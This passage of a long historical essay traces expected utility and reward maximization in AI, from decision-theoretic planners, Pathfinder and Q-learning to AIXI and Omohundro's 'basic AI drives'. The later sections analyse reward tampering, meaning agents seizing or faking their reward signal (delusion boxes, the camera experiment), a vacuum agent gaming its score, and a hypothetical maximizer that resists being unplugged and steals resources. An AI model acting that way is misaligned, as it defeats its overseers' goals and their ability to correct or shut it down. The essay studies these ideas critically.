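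If the box holds, the plan is worth 200 − 13 − 36 − 20 − 5 = 126. If it collapses, the monkey has spent 69 for nothing. The expected utility is 0.8 × 126 − 0.2 × 69 = 87. The planner can then look for improvements:

| Plan | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Use the box and give up if it collapses | 87 |
| Use the box and fetch another if it collapses | 96 |
| Thump the box first, at a cost of 10, and give up if it is cardboard | 88 |
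| Inspect the box from a distance first, at a cost of 20, and give up if it looks like cardboard | 69 |

Thumping always gives the right answer. One time in five it saves the monkey 56 units of wasted pushing and climbing. That averages 11.2, barely more than the 10 units thumping uses. The distant inspection uses more than thumping and is wrong one time in ten.

Feldman and Sproull combined utilities with symbolic planning. The preconditions kept the planner from considering foolish plans, such as reaching for the bananas from across the room, and the utilities then ranked the sensible ones. They pointed out that STRIPS itself had used a simple number, the count of steps in a plan, to guide its search. Sproull described the scheme at greater length in *Strategy Construction using a Synthesis of Heuristic and Decision-Theoretic Methods* (1977), a report for the Xerox research centre in Palo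 Alto.

They also asked when the monkey should stop planning and start walking. The plan with a second box is worth 96, and they showed that further planning could not raise this above 104, so more planning is a waste if it costs more than 8. They admitted that this test was crude, because it compares the cost of planning with the largest possible gain rather than the likely gain. For another decade, most planning researchers ignored the idea of plans with costs and uncertain outcomes.

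### The return of probability

Peter Cheeseman, then at the institute that had built Shakey, attacked the substitutes for probability in his 1985 paper "In Defense of Probability". He argued that AI researchers had rejected probability because they took it to mean a frequency over a long run of cases, for which they seldom had data. If a probability is instead a degree of belief given the evidence, as Savage thought, then a machine or an expert always has one, however vague the evidence. This was a good answer to the complaint that the numbers were unavailable, but it did not reduce how many were needed.

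Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, reduced the number of probabilities that had to be specified. In *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* (1988), he represented a problem as a Bayesian network, with an arrow to each variable from the variables that directly influence it. Each variable needs only a table of its probabilities given those direct influences, and the product of the tables gives the probability of any complete situation. A single table covering every combination of thirty yes-or-no variables would need about a billion numbers. If no variable has more than three direct influences, the network's tables need at most 30 × 2³ = 240. Exact calculations can still take impractically long in the worst case, but they were manageable for many practical networks.

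A Bayesian network represents beliefs but not preferences. *Decision Theory in Expert Systems and Artificial Intelligence*, which Eric Horvitz, John Breese and Max Henrion published in the same year as Pearl's book, argued that AI should adopt the rest of decision theory too. Horvitz and Breese had studied at Stanford, where Ronald Howard taught decision analysis, and the paper presented that field's methods to AI researchers as tools for building expert systems.

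### An influence diagram

One of those tools was the influence diagram, which Howard and James Matheson had developed as a compact alternative to the decision tree. It adds decisions and a value to a network of uncertain events. The following example, with invented numbers, simplifies a model that Henrion and a colleague built to advise apple growers about a root fungus. Round brackets mark uncertain events, square brackets mark a decision, and angle brackets mark the quantity the grower cares about.

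```
(Drought) ----> (Root damage) <---- (Infection)
                      |                  |
                      v                  v
                 [Fungicide?] -----> <Net cost>
```

The arrow into the decision means that the grower will know about the root damage when she decides. Suppose that 20 per cent of trees have the infection and, independently, 25 per cent have suffered from drought. Either one damages the roots, and nothing else does. The costs per tree are:

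| | Infected | Not infected |
|---|---|---|
| Fungicide | $50 | $30 |
| No fungicide | $100 | $0 |

The chance that a tree has damaged roots is 1 − 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.4. When the grower sees damage, the probability of infection rises from 0.2 to 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. On average, treating the tree then costs $40 and leaving it alone costs $50, so she should treat it.

If she learns that the tree has been through a drought, the damage is no longer evidence of the fungus, and the probability of infection falls back to 0.2. Treatment would cost $34 on average and doing nothing $20, so she should leave the tree alone. If she learns that there was no drought, the infection is certain and she should treat. Among trees with damaged roots, 62.5 per cent have been through a drought, so a grower who checks first pays 0.625 × $20 + 0.375 × $50 = $31.25 on average. Checking is worth up to $8.75 per tree.

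A rule such as "if the roots are damaged, suspect infection" applies just as strongly when drought could also explain the damage, unless its author has added another rule for that case. In the real project, the rule-based version recommended fungicide whenever it suspected the fungus, while the influence diagram weighed the cost of treatment against what it would save. The builders of the rule-based version adjusted it until it agreed with the human expert. When the influence diagram's result differed from the expert's judgment in one case, the analyst asked him whether the calculation might be right, and he changed his mind.

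Henrion and colleagues report a similar result for motorcycle repairs. Mechanics estimated how long each component takes to test and how likely it is to be at fault, and gave the order in which they would test them. The order that takes the least time on average starts with the component that has the lowest ratio of testing time to probability of failure. A part that takes 2 minutes to test and is at fault 20 per cent of the time should come before one that takes 10 minutes and is at fault half the time. In a simulation, this rule took about 20 per cent less time than the mechanics' own sequences. The comparison mostly shows that their sequences did not fit their own estimates. Howard and Raiffa had built decision analysis to correct this kind of failure.

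All these programs advised a person. The costs were the grower's, and she could reject the advice or change the numbers. Henrion and colleagues expected decision theory to be useful for autonomous agents too, but left that subject out of their survey.

### Pathfinder

The most thoroughly tested of the new programs was Pathfinder, which helps pathologists identify diseases from samples of lymph nodes. A team from Stanford and the University of Southern California began it in 1983. The task is hard even for people; specialists change as many as half of the diagnoses that community hospitals send them.

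The team started with methods that did not use probability properly. In *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods*, first presented in 1988, Heckerman (2013) recalls that they switched the program to Bayes' theorem without telling the pathologist who was testing it. After a few cases the pathologist exclaimed, "What did you do to the program? This is fantastic!" Other researchers had been claiming at workshops that the choice of method made little difference in large systems. Heckerman then compared three methods formally, using the same expert's estimates for each, and the Bayesian one did best. He warned against extending the result beyond lymph nodes.

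That version still used the assumptions of Idiot's Bayes. *An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder* (Heckerman and Nathwani, 1991) later compared it with a version that used a network to represent how features depend on one another. The network covered more than 60 diseases and contained 74,854 probabilities, of which the expert had to supply 13,736. The team spent about 85 hours building it, compared with 48 for the simpler version.

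A pathologist entered what she saw in 53 cases. The expert, Bharat Nathwani, then rated each version's list of probabilities on a scale of 0 to 10, without knowing which version had produced it. The network scored about one point higher on average, a difference that would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred. It scored more than 1.5 points higher in 12 cases and more than 1.5 points lower in three.

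Gaining a point on a ten-point scale doesn't show whether the extra work was worthwhile, so they also measured each error by its expected cost to a patient. If a doctor mistakes a viral infection for cat-scratch disease, the patient takes unnecessary antibiotics for a few weeks. If she mistakes Hodgkin's disease for a viral infection, the chance of a cure falls from 90 per cent to less than 20. By this measure, the gain in accuracy outweighed the cost of building the network, and the program's diagnoses were at least as good as the expert's.

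This is good evidence that probability can work in a large and difficult field. But Nathwani had supplied the program's knowledge, and the ratings measured how well the program matched his beliefs, so the ratings would not expose mistakes that he and the program shared. A commercial version, Intellipath, sold more than 250 copies. *Toward Normative Expert Systems* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani, 1992) presented the program as one of a growing number built on probability and decision theory. The program used expected utility mainly to choose which feature the pathologist should look for next, and left treatment decisions to the doctors.

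### Goals as statements about utility

The simplest way to turn a planner's goal into a utility function is to assign 1 to every outcome in which the goal is met and 0 to every other. Expected utility is then the probability of success. A planner that accepts any plan with a 95 per cent chance of success can stop at the first one it finds, but a planner that maximizes expected utility prefers a plan with a 96 per cent chance, however much trouble the improvement causes, because its utility depends only on whether the goal is met.

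Michael Wellman and Jon Doyle proposed a more modest translation in 1991. In their account, having a goal means preferring any outcome that meets it to an otherwise identical outcome that does not. A goal is therefore a partial description of someone's preferences. *Background to Qualitative Decision Theory* (Doyle and Thomason, 1999) illustrates this with a man named Aethelred, who tells a financial planner that he wants to retire at 60. He does not say how much income he would give up to do so, or that he wants to retire early partly because he worries about his health. Doyle and Thomason say a good adviser would be willing to challenge the goal. They also say traditional decision theory has no formal way to express such goals, although people nearly always begin with them.

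In *Do the Right Thing* (1991), Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald of the University of California, Berkeley, treated each computation as an action with its own expected utility. Good had counted the effort of calculation against expected utility, and Feldman and Sproull had put a limit on it. Suppose a program's best move is worth 10, and a rival move is equally likely to be worth 4 or 12. A computation that reveals the rival's value will lead the program to switch half the time and gain 2 when it does, so the computation is worth 1 on average. The program should do it if the time it takes reduces utility by less than that. If the rival were worth either 7 or 9, the same computation could never change the decision and would be worth nothing. Simon's objection, that deciding how long to think also takes thought, still applied, so their programs considered only one step of computation at a time.

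### From plans to policies

A STRIPS plan is a fixed sequence of actions, so it is little use when actions can have unintended results, as when a robot's wheels slip. In the early 1990s, planning researchers began to adopt Markov decision processes, the framework behind Bellman's equation. These replace the fixed plan with a policy and the goal with rewards or costs.

Suppose a robot fails to move one time in five and stays where it is, so each square takes 1.25 attempts on average. A safe route of four squares takes 5 attempts. A short cut past a staircase has two squares and takes 2.5, but carries a 5 per cent chance that the robot falls. If a fall is as bad as 20 extra attempts, the short cut is equivalent to 3.5 attempts and is the better route, but if a fall is as bad as 100, the short cut is equivalent to 7.5 and the robot should take the safe route. A planner given only the goal of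 arriving would have no basis for choosing the longer route.

The new planners still faced Bellman's curse of dimensionality. Researchers therefore described actions by the few facts they change, much as STRIPS had, and tried to plan for groups of states at once. In *Introduction to This Special Issue*, Haddawy (1999) reported a surge of interest in decision-theoretic methods over the previous five years. This suggests that utilities became common in AI only in the mid-1990s, about forty years after Savage's book.

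### Brooks's robots

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought planners of every kind were solving the wrong problem. Shakey had worked in specially prepared rooms and spent most of its time updating a symbolic model of them. From the mid-1980s Brooks built robots that had no such model and instead used layers of simple behaviours, each connecting sensors to motors. In one early robot, the lowest layer moved it away from anything that came too close, the next made it wander, and the third sent it toward distant places it could see. Each higher layer could override the one below, and the lower layers kept working if the higher ones failed.

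Another of the group's robots, Herbert, collected empty drink cans from people's desks. When its wheels stopped, its arm began to search for a can, and when something came between its fingers, the hand closed. Brooks liked to say that the world is its own best model. Each of Herbert's behaviours responded to what the sensors detected at that moment, and no part of the robot stored a plan.

These robots were the closest thing in AI to the regulators of the 1940s. Brooks knew of the connection and discussed Ashby and Grey Walter's tortoises in a 1991 essay, "Intelligence Without Reason". His machines moved through ordinary offices far better than their predecessors, which is good evidence that much competent behaviour requires neither forecasts nor utilities. But giving Herbert a new errand meant redesigning its behaviours, whereas Shakey's operators could type in a new goal. The philosopher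 David Kirsh objected in 1991 that many human tasks depend on things that aren't in view, such as a meeting next week, which Brooks's robots had no way to represent. By the mid-1990s many roboticists had combined the two approaches, using quick feedback loops for movement and a slower planner to choose destinations.

### The textbook of 1995

*Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995), by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, brought these traditions together by describing every AI program as an agent, something that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. Its second chapter arranges agents in order of increasing sophistication, with an automated taxi as the example:

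- A simple reflex agent brakes when the car in front brakes.
- An agent that keeps track of the world also remembers the car that has just passed out of view.
- A goal-based agent chooses turns that lead to the passenger's destination.
- A utility-based agent compares the routes that get there by how quick, safe and cheap they are.

A thermostat belongs on the first step and STRIPS on the third. The book's argument for the fourth step is that goals only separate success from failure. They don't determine how the taxi should trade speed against safety, or how it should choose between two goals when it isn't certain to achieve either. This argument is strong for a taxi but weaker for a machine with one attainable goal and little at stake.

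The book defines an ideal rational agent as one that takes whatever action is expected to maximize its performance measure, given what it has perceived and what it knows. The performance measure is the designer's standard of success and need not be contained in the agent, so a reflex agent can be rational if no other behaviour available to it is expected to score higher. A later chapter on decisions defines rationality as choosing the action with the highest expected utility, then presents Savage's and Bellman's methods. A reader can easily merge the two definitions and conclude that a rational machine must contain a utility function.

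The book's website lists more than 1,500 schools that have used one of its editions. Russell still teaches the definition. In their 2021 lecture slides, Russell and Song write that utilities "summarize the agent's goals" and that designers "hard-wire utilities and let behaviors emerge". Other textbooks are similar. *Preferences and Utility*, a section of *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, defines an agent as rational if it obeys six axioms close to von Neumann and Morgenstern's, and leaves readers to decide whether this matches their own idea of rationality. The chapter's *References and Further Reading* traces the subject to von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, Howard and Matheson, and Bellman, nearly all of whom wrote for economists, statisticians and managers.

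Russell and Norvig's definition takes the performance measure as given. In their 1995 edition, they suggested that a plausible measure for a vacuum-cleaning agent was the amount of dirt it picked up in an eight-hour shift. In the second edition (2003), they noted that such an agent could score higher by dumping the dirt back on the floor and cleaning it up again, and advised designers to reward a clean floor instead. Russell later criticized giving machines fixed objectives at all.

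## Reward maximization from Klopf to AIXI, 1972–2026

The taxi in Russell and Norvig's textbook gets its utilities from a designer, but an animal has to learn by trial which actions are good for it. Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI that builds machines to learn this way, from a numerical signal called reward. Two of its founders, Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton, took the idea of a maximizing agent from Harry Klopf's theory of the brain, which Klopf had openly opposed to Ashby's regulators.

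### Klopf's heterostat

Ashby had concluded that most or all of a normal adult's behaviour aims at homeostasis, the steady condition that keeps an organism alive. Klopf (1972) disagreed in *Brain Function and Adaptive Systems*, a report for the US Air Force: "Animals are not homeostats, they are heterostats." A heterostat moves toward the maximum of some internal variable and may never reach it.

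Klopf got there by analogy. A brain resembles a society, he reasoned, with neurons in place of people. Aristotle had observed that people seek happiness, so perhaps a neuron seeks pleasure too, which for a neuron would be excitation. Klopf admitted that this was not rigorous, but it gave him a definite learning rule:

1. A neuron fires, then waits up to a few seconds to see what follows.
2. If more excitation follows, it strengthens the excitatory connections that had just made it fire.
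3. If inhibition follows, it strengthens the inhibitory connections that were active at the time.

Over time the neuron would come to fire when firing brought excitation. An animal still has to keep its temperature and blood sugar within limits, but Klopf treated this homeostasis as a subgoal, because an animal that neglects its body soon loses its sources of pleasure. He inferred that survival may matter less to living things than biologists had assumed.

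He also noticed that a neuron could succeed trivially by turning its excitatory connections up to their limit and its inhibitory ones down to zero, whatever was happening outside. Klopf excluded this from his rule because such a neuron would learn nothing. Designers of much more capable maximizers later ran into the same problem.

Klopf's evidence was thin. He showed that the theory could account for some known results on conditioning, epilepsy and electrical stimulation of the brain, and then extended it to families, cities and nations. But from 1977 the Air Force paid a group at the University of Massachusetts to investigate the idea, with Klopf as project engineer. In *Goal Seeking Components for Adaptive Intelligence*, Barto and Sutton (1981) reported that hardly anyone had studied learning rules like his. They kept the rule without committing to the neurology, and called their components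 "adaptive elements" rather than models of neurons.

Barto and Sutton distinguished searches by whether the searcher can recognize what she is looking for. Someone looking for her keys knows when she has found them, but someone looking for the best restaurant in town may have an excellent dinner and still not know whether there is a better one. A thermostat or a theorem prover can detect when it has finished, but a reward-maximizing machine can't, so it has to keep comparing options. They thought, however, that both homeostasis and the optimization of a function were too simple to explain even the simplest learning in animals. In their framework, a learner has to find the best action for each of many situations.

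Klopf's influence lasted. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement learning*, the second edition of the field's standard textbook, dedicated the book to his memory.

### Return, value and Q-learning

A reinforcement learner observes a state, takes an action, and receives a reward and a new state. Its aim is to make the return large. The return is the total of future rewards, usually with later ones discounted:

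G = r₁ + γ · r₂ + γ² · r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives on the third step adds 8.1 to the return. The value of a state is the expected return from that state under a given policy.

This is Bellman's problem, except that the learner doesn't know the transition probabilities. In 1989 Christopher Watkins, a doctoral student at Cambridge, found a way to do without them. His method, Q-learning, stores a number Q(s, a) for each state and action, an estimate of the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step the learner corrects one number:

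Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The term in brackets is the difference between a new estimate, which includes the reward that has just arrived, and the old one. The step size α sets how much of that difference to remove.

Suppose a simulated mouse starts in a room with a lever and a door. The lever gives a reward of 1 and ends the run. The door gives no reward and leads to a second room, where cheese gives a reward of 10 and ends the run. All estimates start at 0, α is 0.5, γ is 0.9, and the mouse reaches the cheese in three runs.

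| Run | New estimate for the door | New estimate for the cheese |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 + 0.5 × (0.9 × 0 − 0) = 0 | 0 + 0.5 × (10 − 0) = 5 |
| 2 | 0 + 0.5 × (0.9 × 5 − 0) = 2.25 | 5 + 0.5 × (10 − 5) = 7.5 |
| 3 | 2.25 + 0.5 × (0.9 × 7.5 − 2.25) = 4.5 | 7.5 + 0.5 × (10 − 7.5) = 8.75 |

The mouse learns nothing about the door on the first run, because it does not yet know about the cheese. From the second run on, its estimate of the door's value rises toward the true value of 9, well above the lever's 1. With a discount factor of 0.05, the door would be worth only 0.5, and the mouse should press the lever.

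Like Samuel's checkers program, the learner improves by reducing an error, but it can get stuck. A mouse that tried the lever first and always chose the action with the highest estimate would never open the door. Watkins and Peter Dayan proved in 1992 that the estimates converge to the true values if the learner keeps trying every action in every state and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate.

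Sutton, Barto and Williams (1991) presented Q-learning to control engineers as a simple, direct method of adaptive optimal control. They contrasted optimization with tracking, the regulator's task of following a set value. Barto (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a personal history, recalls that the subject stayed on the margin of AI until relatively recently. In 2013 the London company DeepMind combined Q-learning with a neural network and used Atari game scores as rewards. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, notes that the program learned seven games and beat human experts at three. Barto and Sutton won the 2024 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing.

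### The reward hypothesis

In 2004 Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which says that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximizing the expected sum of a single numerical reward. He also likes John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, which he repeated in a conversation published by AIhub. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) points out that if both are right, solving reinforcement learning is enough to build AI. *Reward Is Enough* (2021), by Sutton and three colleagues at DeepMind, went further and argued that reward maximization could also account for perception, language and social intelligence. *Reward is not enough* (Glukhov, 2022) replied that it explains none of these, and traced the idea to the self-interested "economic man" of the textbooks and to behaviourist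 psychology.

Whether Sutton's hypothesis is true depends heavily on what counts as a goal. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) observes that it is trivially true if the goal is to follow some fixed policy, because the reward can be +1 whenever the agent does what the policy prescribes and −1 otherwise. We could describe a thermostat or a brick as a reward maximizer in this way without learning anything about it.

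Bowling and his co-authors treat a goal as a set of preferences over whole histories of observations and actions, including gambles over histories. If these preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, each history has a utility, and the reward for a step can be the change in utility it produces. But calculating this reward might require remembering everything that has happened so far. In reinforcement learning the reward normally depends only on the latest step, which requires a fifth axiom. Putting the same experience before two possible futures may shrink the strength of the preference between them by a factor that depends only on that experience, but it may not change the preference in any other way. A diner who prefers steak to fish, except on days when she had steak for lunch, breaks this axiom. Bowling and his co-authors prove that preferences fit a reward of the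 usual kind exactly when they satisfy all five axioms.

Some ordinary goals do not fit reward maximization. For example, a delivery firm may want to make as many deliveries as possible while keeping its vans within their energy budget on average.

| Plan | Deliveries | Energy left over |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | −2 |
| Slow | 6 | 0 |
| Rest | 0 | +4 |

The firm must choose Slow over Fast, because Fast exceeds the budget. If a coin decides each morning whether the vans rest or follow the chosen plan, the firm averages 5 deliveries with Fast and has 1 unit of energy left over, while with Slow it averages 3 deliveries and has 2 units left over. Both are now within budget, so the firm prefers Fast. Mixing each plan with the same third plan, resting, has reversed the firm's preference. This violates independence, so no reward function represents this goal.

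David Abel and colleagues gave a type of example in 2021 that shows another failure. A robot may drive on the left in both of two streets or on the right in both, but must not switch. If each street has its own reward for each side, the two mixed routes have the same combined total as the two consistent routes, so the mixed routes can't both score lower than the consistent ones. A designer can fix this by letting the reward depend on which side the robot used in the first street. The delivery firm's goal is harder to fix, but she can keep the energy limit as a separate constraint and use a method designed for constraints.

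Bowling and colleagues point out, fairly, that people who violate the axioms may be pursuing a consistent goal inconsistently. Incomplete goals are a harder objection to answer. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Abel and two co-authors count the reward hypothesis among the field's dogmas because a single reward cannot represent someone who finds two goods, such as justice and mercy, incomparable. In the same year, Rohan Subramani and colleagues compared 17 ways of specifying an objective and found that none was both the most expressive and easy to optimize. By then the hypothesis looked more like a restriction that designers accept in return for good algorithms than a discovery about purposes. Reinforcement learning had also succeeded without the axioms. Bowling and colleagues date the first decision-theoretic analysis of its standard objectives to 2019, thirty years after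 Q-learning.

### AIXI

Marcus Hutter, a German physicist working at an AI institute in Switzerland, took reward for granted and asked what a learner with unlimited computing power should do in a completely unknown world. He described his answer, AIXI, in 2000 and in a book of 2005. At step k, AIXI takes the action

a_k = argmax over a_k of Σ over o_k r_k … max over a_m of Σ over o_m r_m [r_k + … + r_m] · Σ over q of 2^(−ℓ(q))

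where the last sum covers every program q for which U(q, a_1 … a_m) = o_1 r_1 … o_m r_m. The letters a, o and r stand for actions, observations and rewards, and m is the last step the agent cares about. The parts are:

- U is the reference machine, a computer that can run any program. Each program q is a hypothesis about the world: given the agent's actions, it outputs observations and rewards.
- The last sum keeps only those programs that reproduce everything AIXI has seen so far and then produce the future under consideration.
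- 2^(−ℓ(q)) is the weight of a program ℓ(q) bits long. Each extra bit halves it, so simple worlds count for more.
- The bracket is the total reward from now until step m.
- The alternating maxima and sums solve a decision tree, as Raiffa's students did. AIXI averages over what the world may do and takes the best action at each of its own turns.

Suppose AIXI has pressed a button twice and received a reward of 1 each time. A 10-bit program describes a button that always gives this reward, and a 14-bit program describes one that gives it twice and then never again. If these were the only candidates, the first would have 2⁴ = 16 times the weight of the second, and AIXI would assign a probability of 16/17 to getting the reward on the next press.

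AIXI is Savage's agent with its starting probabilities specified. Savage let people start from any consistent probabilities, but Hutter derived them from the lengths of programs, following work Ray Solomonoff published in 1964.

Nobody can build AIXI, because it would have to run every program of every length, and some of these run forever without producing the next output. Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify them all. Hutter also described a version limited to programs of at most l bits that run for at most t steps, but the time it needs for each action grows as t · 2^l. In 2011 Joel Veness, Hutter and others built a small approximation that considers only a narrow class of worlds, and it learned to play noughts and crosses, a simplified poker and a version of Pac-Man. Exact maximization is impractical even for much simpler learners. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*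 (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) calls expected utility the "de facto theory of rationality" in AI, but notes that there is no efficient way to calculate the best policy for a Markov decision process whose probabilities are unknown.

Hutter proved that AIXI is optimal, in the sense that no agent gets a higher average reward across all the programs, weighted as in the formula. This doesn't guarantee that AIXI will do well in the actual world. If one of two doors hides a fatal trap and nothing distinguishes them, AIXI, like any other agent, may choose the wrong one.

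### Intelligence as expected reward

Shane Legg, Hutter's doctoral student and later a co-founder of DeepMind, wanted a definition of intelligence that would apply to any machine. From dozens of existing definitions, he and Hutter distilled the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In 2007 they turned this into a formula for the intelligence of an agent π:

Υ(π) = Σ over μ of 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

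The sum covers every computable environment μ. V(π, μ) is the expected total reward that π gets in μ, with rewards scaled so that the total never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program for μ on the reference machine.

A toy version has two environments, a simple one with K = 2 and weight 1/4, and a complicated one with K = 5 and weight 1/32.

| | Reward in simple environment | Reward in complicated environment | Υ |
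|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.225 + 0.006 = 0.231 |
| Agent B | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.150 + 0.031 = 0.181 |

Agent A is the more intelligent by this measure, although B has the higher plain average, because failure in a simple environment costs more.

The agent with the highest possible Υ is essentially AIXI. Maximizing expected reward had been a theory of rational choice and then a design method, and now it was the definition of intelligence. Suppose a third agent could get the full reward of 1 in the simple environment but stops at 0.8 because it considers that enough. It scores lower there than an otherwise identical agent that continues, so by definition it is less intelligent. Simon's house seller likewise counts as slightly less intelligent for taking the first good offer, even if she knows how to get a better one.

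Legg and Hutter's informal definition of intelligence refers to achieving goals, and a regulator that holds a room at 20 degrees in all weather fully achieves its goal. Maximization becomes a requirement only when they translate "goal" into "reward". They could defend this by saying that any test of ability assumes the candidate is trying, and that stopping early is like leaving an exam before the end. That is reasonable for a test, but it leaves their formula as poor evidence that intelligent machines will be maximizers, because under it, only a maximizer can be fully intelligent.

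### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the computer it runs on. If another reference machine needed 5 bits for the simple environment in the toy example and 2 for the complicated one, A would score 0.078 and B 0.269, and B would be more intelligent.

The standard reply is that any universal machine can imitate any other with a translation program of fixed length, so program lengths differ by at most a constant. This works for a system that only predicts, because enough data outweighs any constant, but Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that it fails for an agent that acts. They constructed reference machines on which the shortest programs describe a world that gives reward as usual while the agent follows some fixed policy, such as doing nothing, and gives zero reward forever once it deviates. As long as AIXI on such a machine still expects some reward from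 doing nothing, it does nothing and never collects the data that would correct its beliefs.

Leike and Hutter also showed that, on a suitable machine, a program that follows almost any fixed rule can score close to the maximum on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. Hutter had given a second sense in which AIXI is optimal, that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in some. He and Leike proved that every agent has this property, since for any behaviour there is an environment that rewards exactly that behaviour. They concluded that Legg and Hutter's measure is "entirely subjective".

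One remedy is to require a small, natural reference machine, but nobody has found an agreed test of naturalness. Another is to change the agent. Bowling and his co-authors cite 2015 work by Peter Sunehag and Hutter on optimistic agents, which act on the most favourable hypothesis that still fits the evidence and so try things that a pessimist would avoid. Such agents can do strictly better than expected-utility maximizers, which is hard to reconcile with treating expected-utility maximization as perfect rationality.

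### Seizing the reward signal

AIXI receives its reward through a sensor or a wire, and its formula doesn't include what the reward was meant to measure. Suppose engineers want a warm room and use the thermometer reading as the reward. An agent that understands thermometers will see that putting a candle under the bulb is easier than heating the room. A candle would also give a thermostat a false reading, but a thermostat doesn't search for ways to change its reading.

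Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau analysed this problem in 2011. They imagined a "delusion box" that lets an agent rewrite its own observations, and asked which ideal agents would use it. They argued that an agent like AIXI would use it to give itself the maximum reward at every step, and that an agent whose goal is to observe some particular thing would use it too. Only an agent that sought new knowledge would not use the box, because it could already predict everything the box would show.

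Hibbard replies by defining utility on the agent's model of the world instead of on its observations. Suppose the room is at 17 degrees and the candle would raise the thermometer's reading to 40. An agent that maximizes the reading would gain 23 degrees by using the candle. An agent that maximizes its best estimate of the room's temperature would gain nothing, because its model accounts for the candle and the estimate stays at 17. This works well for a thermometer, but in general the agent has to learn its own model. Hibbard expects such models to become too complex for people to understand, so the agent's designers may be unable to find the part of the model that corresponds to what they care about.

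Michael Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in 2022 that an advanced agent won't learn the intended goal from experience alone. In their example, a box displays a number for how well the world is going, and a camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as reward. The agent's data fit two hypotheses equally well: its reward is the number on the box, or its reward is whatever number the camera reads. The agent could find out which is right with a simple experiment, such as holding a paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera.

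These arguments are about agents that plan with good models. The Q-learning mouse's estimate for an action, by contrast, stays at zero until it has tried that action. It would seize its reward only after finding a way by chance, and engineers can try to keep such ways out of its reach. The same caution applies to rewards that a program learns from people's comparisons of its answers. The argument is therefore strong for AIXI, but its strength for a real learner depends on how far the learner plans ahead and whether it has come to pursue the signal at all.

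### A setpoint as a reward

Reward maximization does not have to mean more and more of something. In work published between 2011 and 2014, the neuroscientists Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin joined reinforcement learning to homeostasis. In their theory an animal has setpoints for quantities such as water, temperature and glucose. Its drive D measures how far its body is from them, and the reward for an action is the reduction in drive:

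r_t = D_t − D_{t+1}

Suppose a man's body should hold 40 litres of water but holds 38, and let his drive, D, be the square of the gap, which is 4. The first litre he drinks lowers D to 1, for a reward of 3. The second lowers it to 0, for a reward of 1. A third would take him past the setpoint and bring a reward of −1, so he should stop at two.

One might worry that he would make himself thirsty for the pleasure of drinking. Going from 40 litres to 38 has a reward of −4 and going back has a reward of +4, so without discounting he would break even. With γ = 0.9 the later reward is worth only 3.6, and the detour loses 0.4. In general the discounted return is

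D_0 − (1 − γ) · (D_1 + γ · D_2 + γ² · D_3 + …)

so maximizing it is the same as keeping the discounted total of future gaps as small as possible.

Keramati and Gutkin reverse Klopf's theory by treating reward as a means to keeping the body steady, rather than a steady body as a means to pleasure. Unlike a thermostat, their model can also learn to respond before a disturbance occurs. Alcohol lowers a rat's temperature, and rats that repeatedly receive it after the same signal learn to warm up in advance. A simulated learner with a temperature setpoint learned to do the same, because acting early reduced its total deviation from the setpoint.

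The reward still depends on the animal's own estimate of its condition. A rat judges food partly by taste, before digesting it, which is presumably why it will work for saccharin, a sweetener with no calories.

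## Omohundro, Yudkowsky and Bostrom derive drives from maximization, 2001–2025

Shannon's chess machine could only make chess moves, so it could do nothing about its own off switch. In 2007 Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, considered a chess robot that could also act away from the board, and whose utility was the number of games it won. He concluded that it would resist being unplugged, copy itself onto other people's computers and steal resources, even though nobody had programmed it to. He thought almost any sufficiently powerful AI would behave the same way, whether its designers had used neural networks, theorem provers or something else. His company, Self-Aware Systems, was trying to build software that could rewrite itself.

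### Omohundro's argument

Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), a conference paper that appeared in print in February 2008, is the best-known version of the argument. With his talks from the same months, it comes to this:

1. A system with a goal gains by improving itself, because one improvement makes all its later actions more effective.
2. A system that can modify itself will look for inconsistencies in its choices that cost it resources for no benefit, and remove them.
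3. An agent without such inconsistencies behaves as if it maximizes expected utility, for some utility function and some probabilities.
4. For almost any utility function, a maximizer gains by improving itself further, protecting its utility function from change, guarding against counterfeit utility, protecting itself and acquiring resources.

Omohundro called the tendencies in the fourth step "drives", meaning that a system will have them unless something in its goals counteracts them.

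The second and third steps connect the argument to the economics of the 1940s and 1950s. In his *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk* (2007), Omohundro credited the theory of rational choice to von Neumann and Morgenstern for known odds, and to Savage for unknown odds, along with Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann, who published a simpler version of Savage's result in 1963. According to the *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007), he thought it hard to argue that an AI with a complicated history would obey any list of axioms, and more convincing to show that the AI would lose something by disobeying them. He therefore replaced the axioms with "vulnerabilities", meaning anything that uses up an agent's space, time, matter or energy without benefit by its own standards. One of his examples is a money pump without a trader. Someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley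 to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley will drive in circles.

At Stanford, Omohundro described the risk of such losses as the basic content of the expected-utility theorem. This is not quite right, because the losses come from separate arguments about money pumps and Dutch books, not from the theorem itself.

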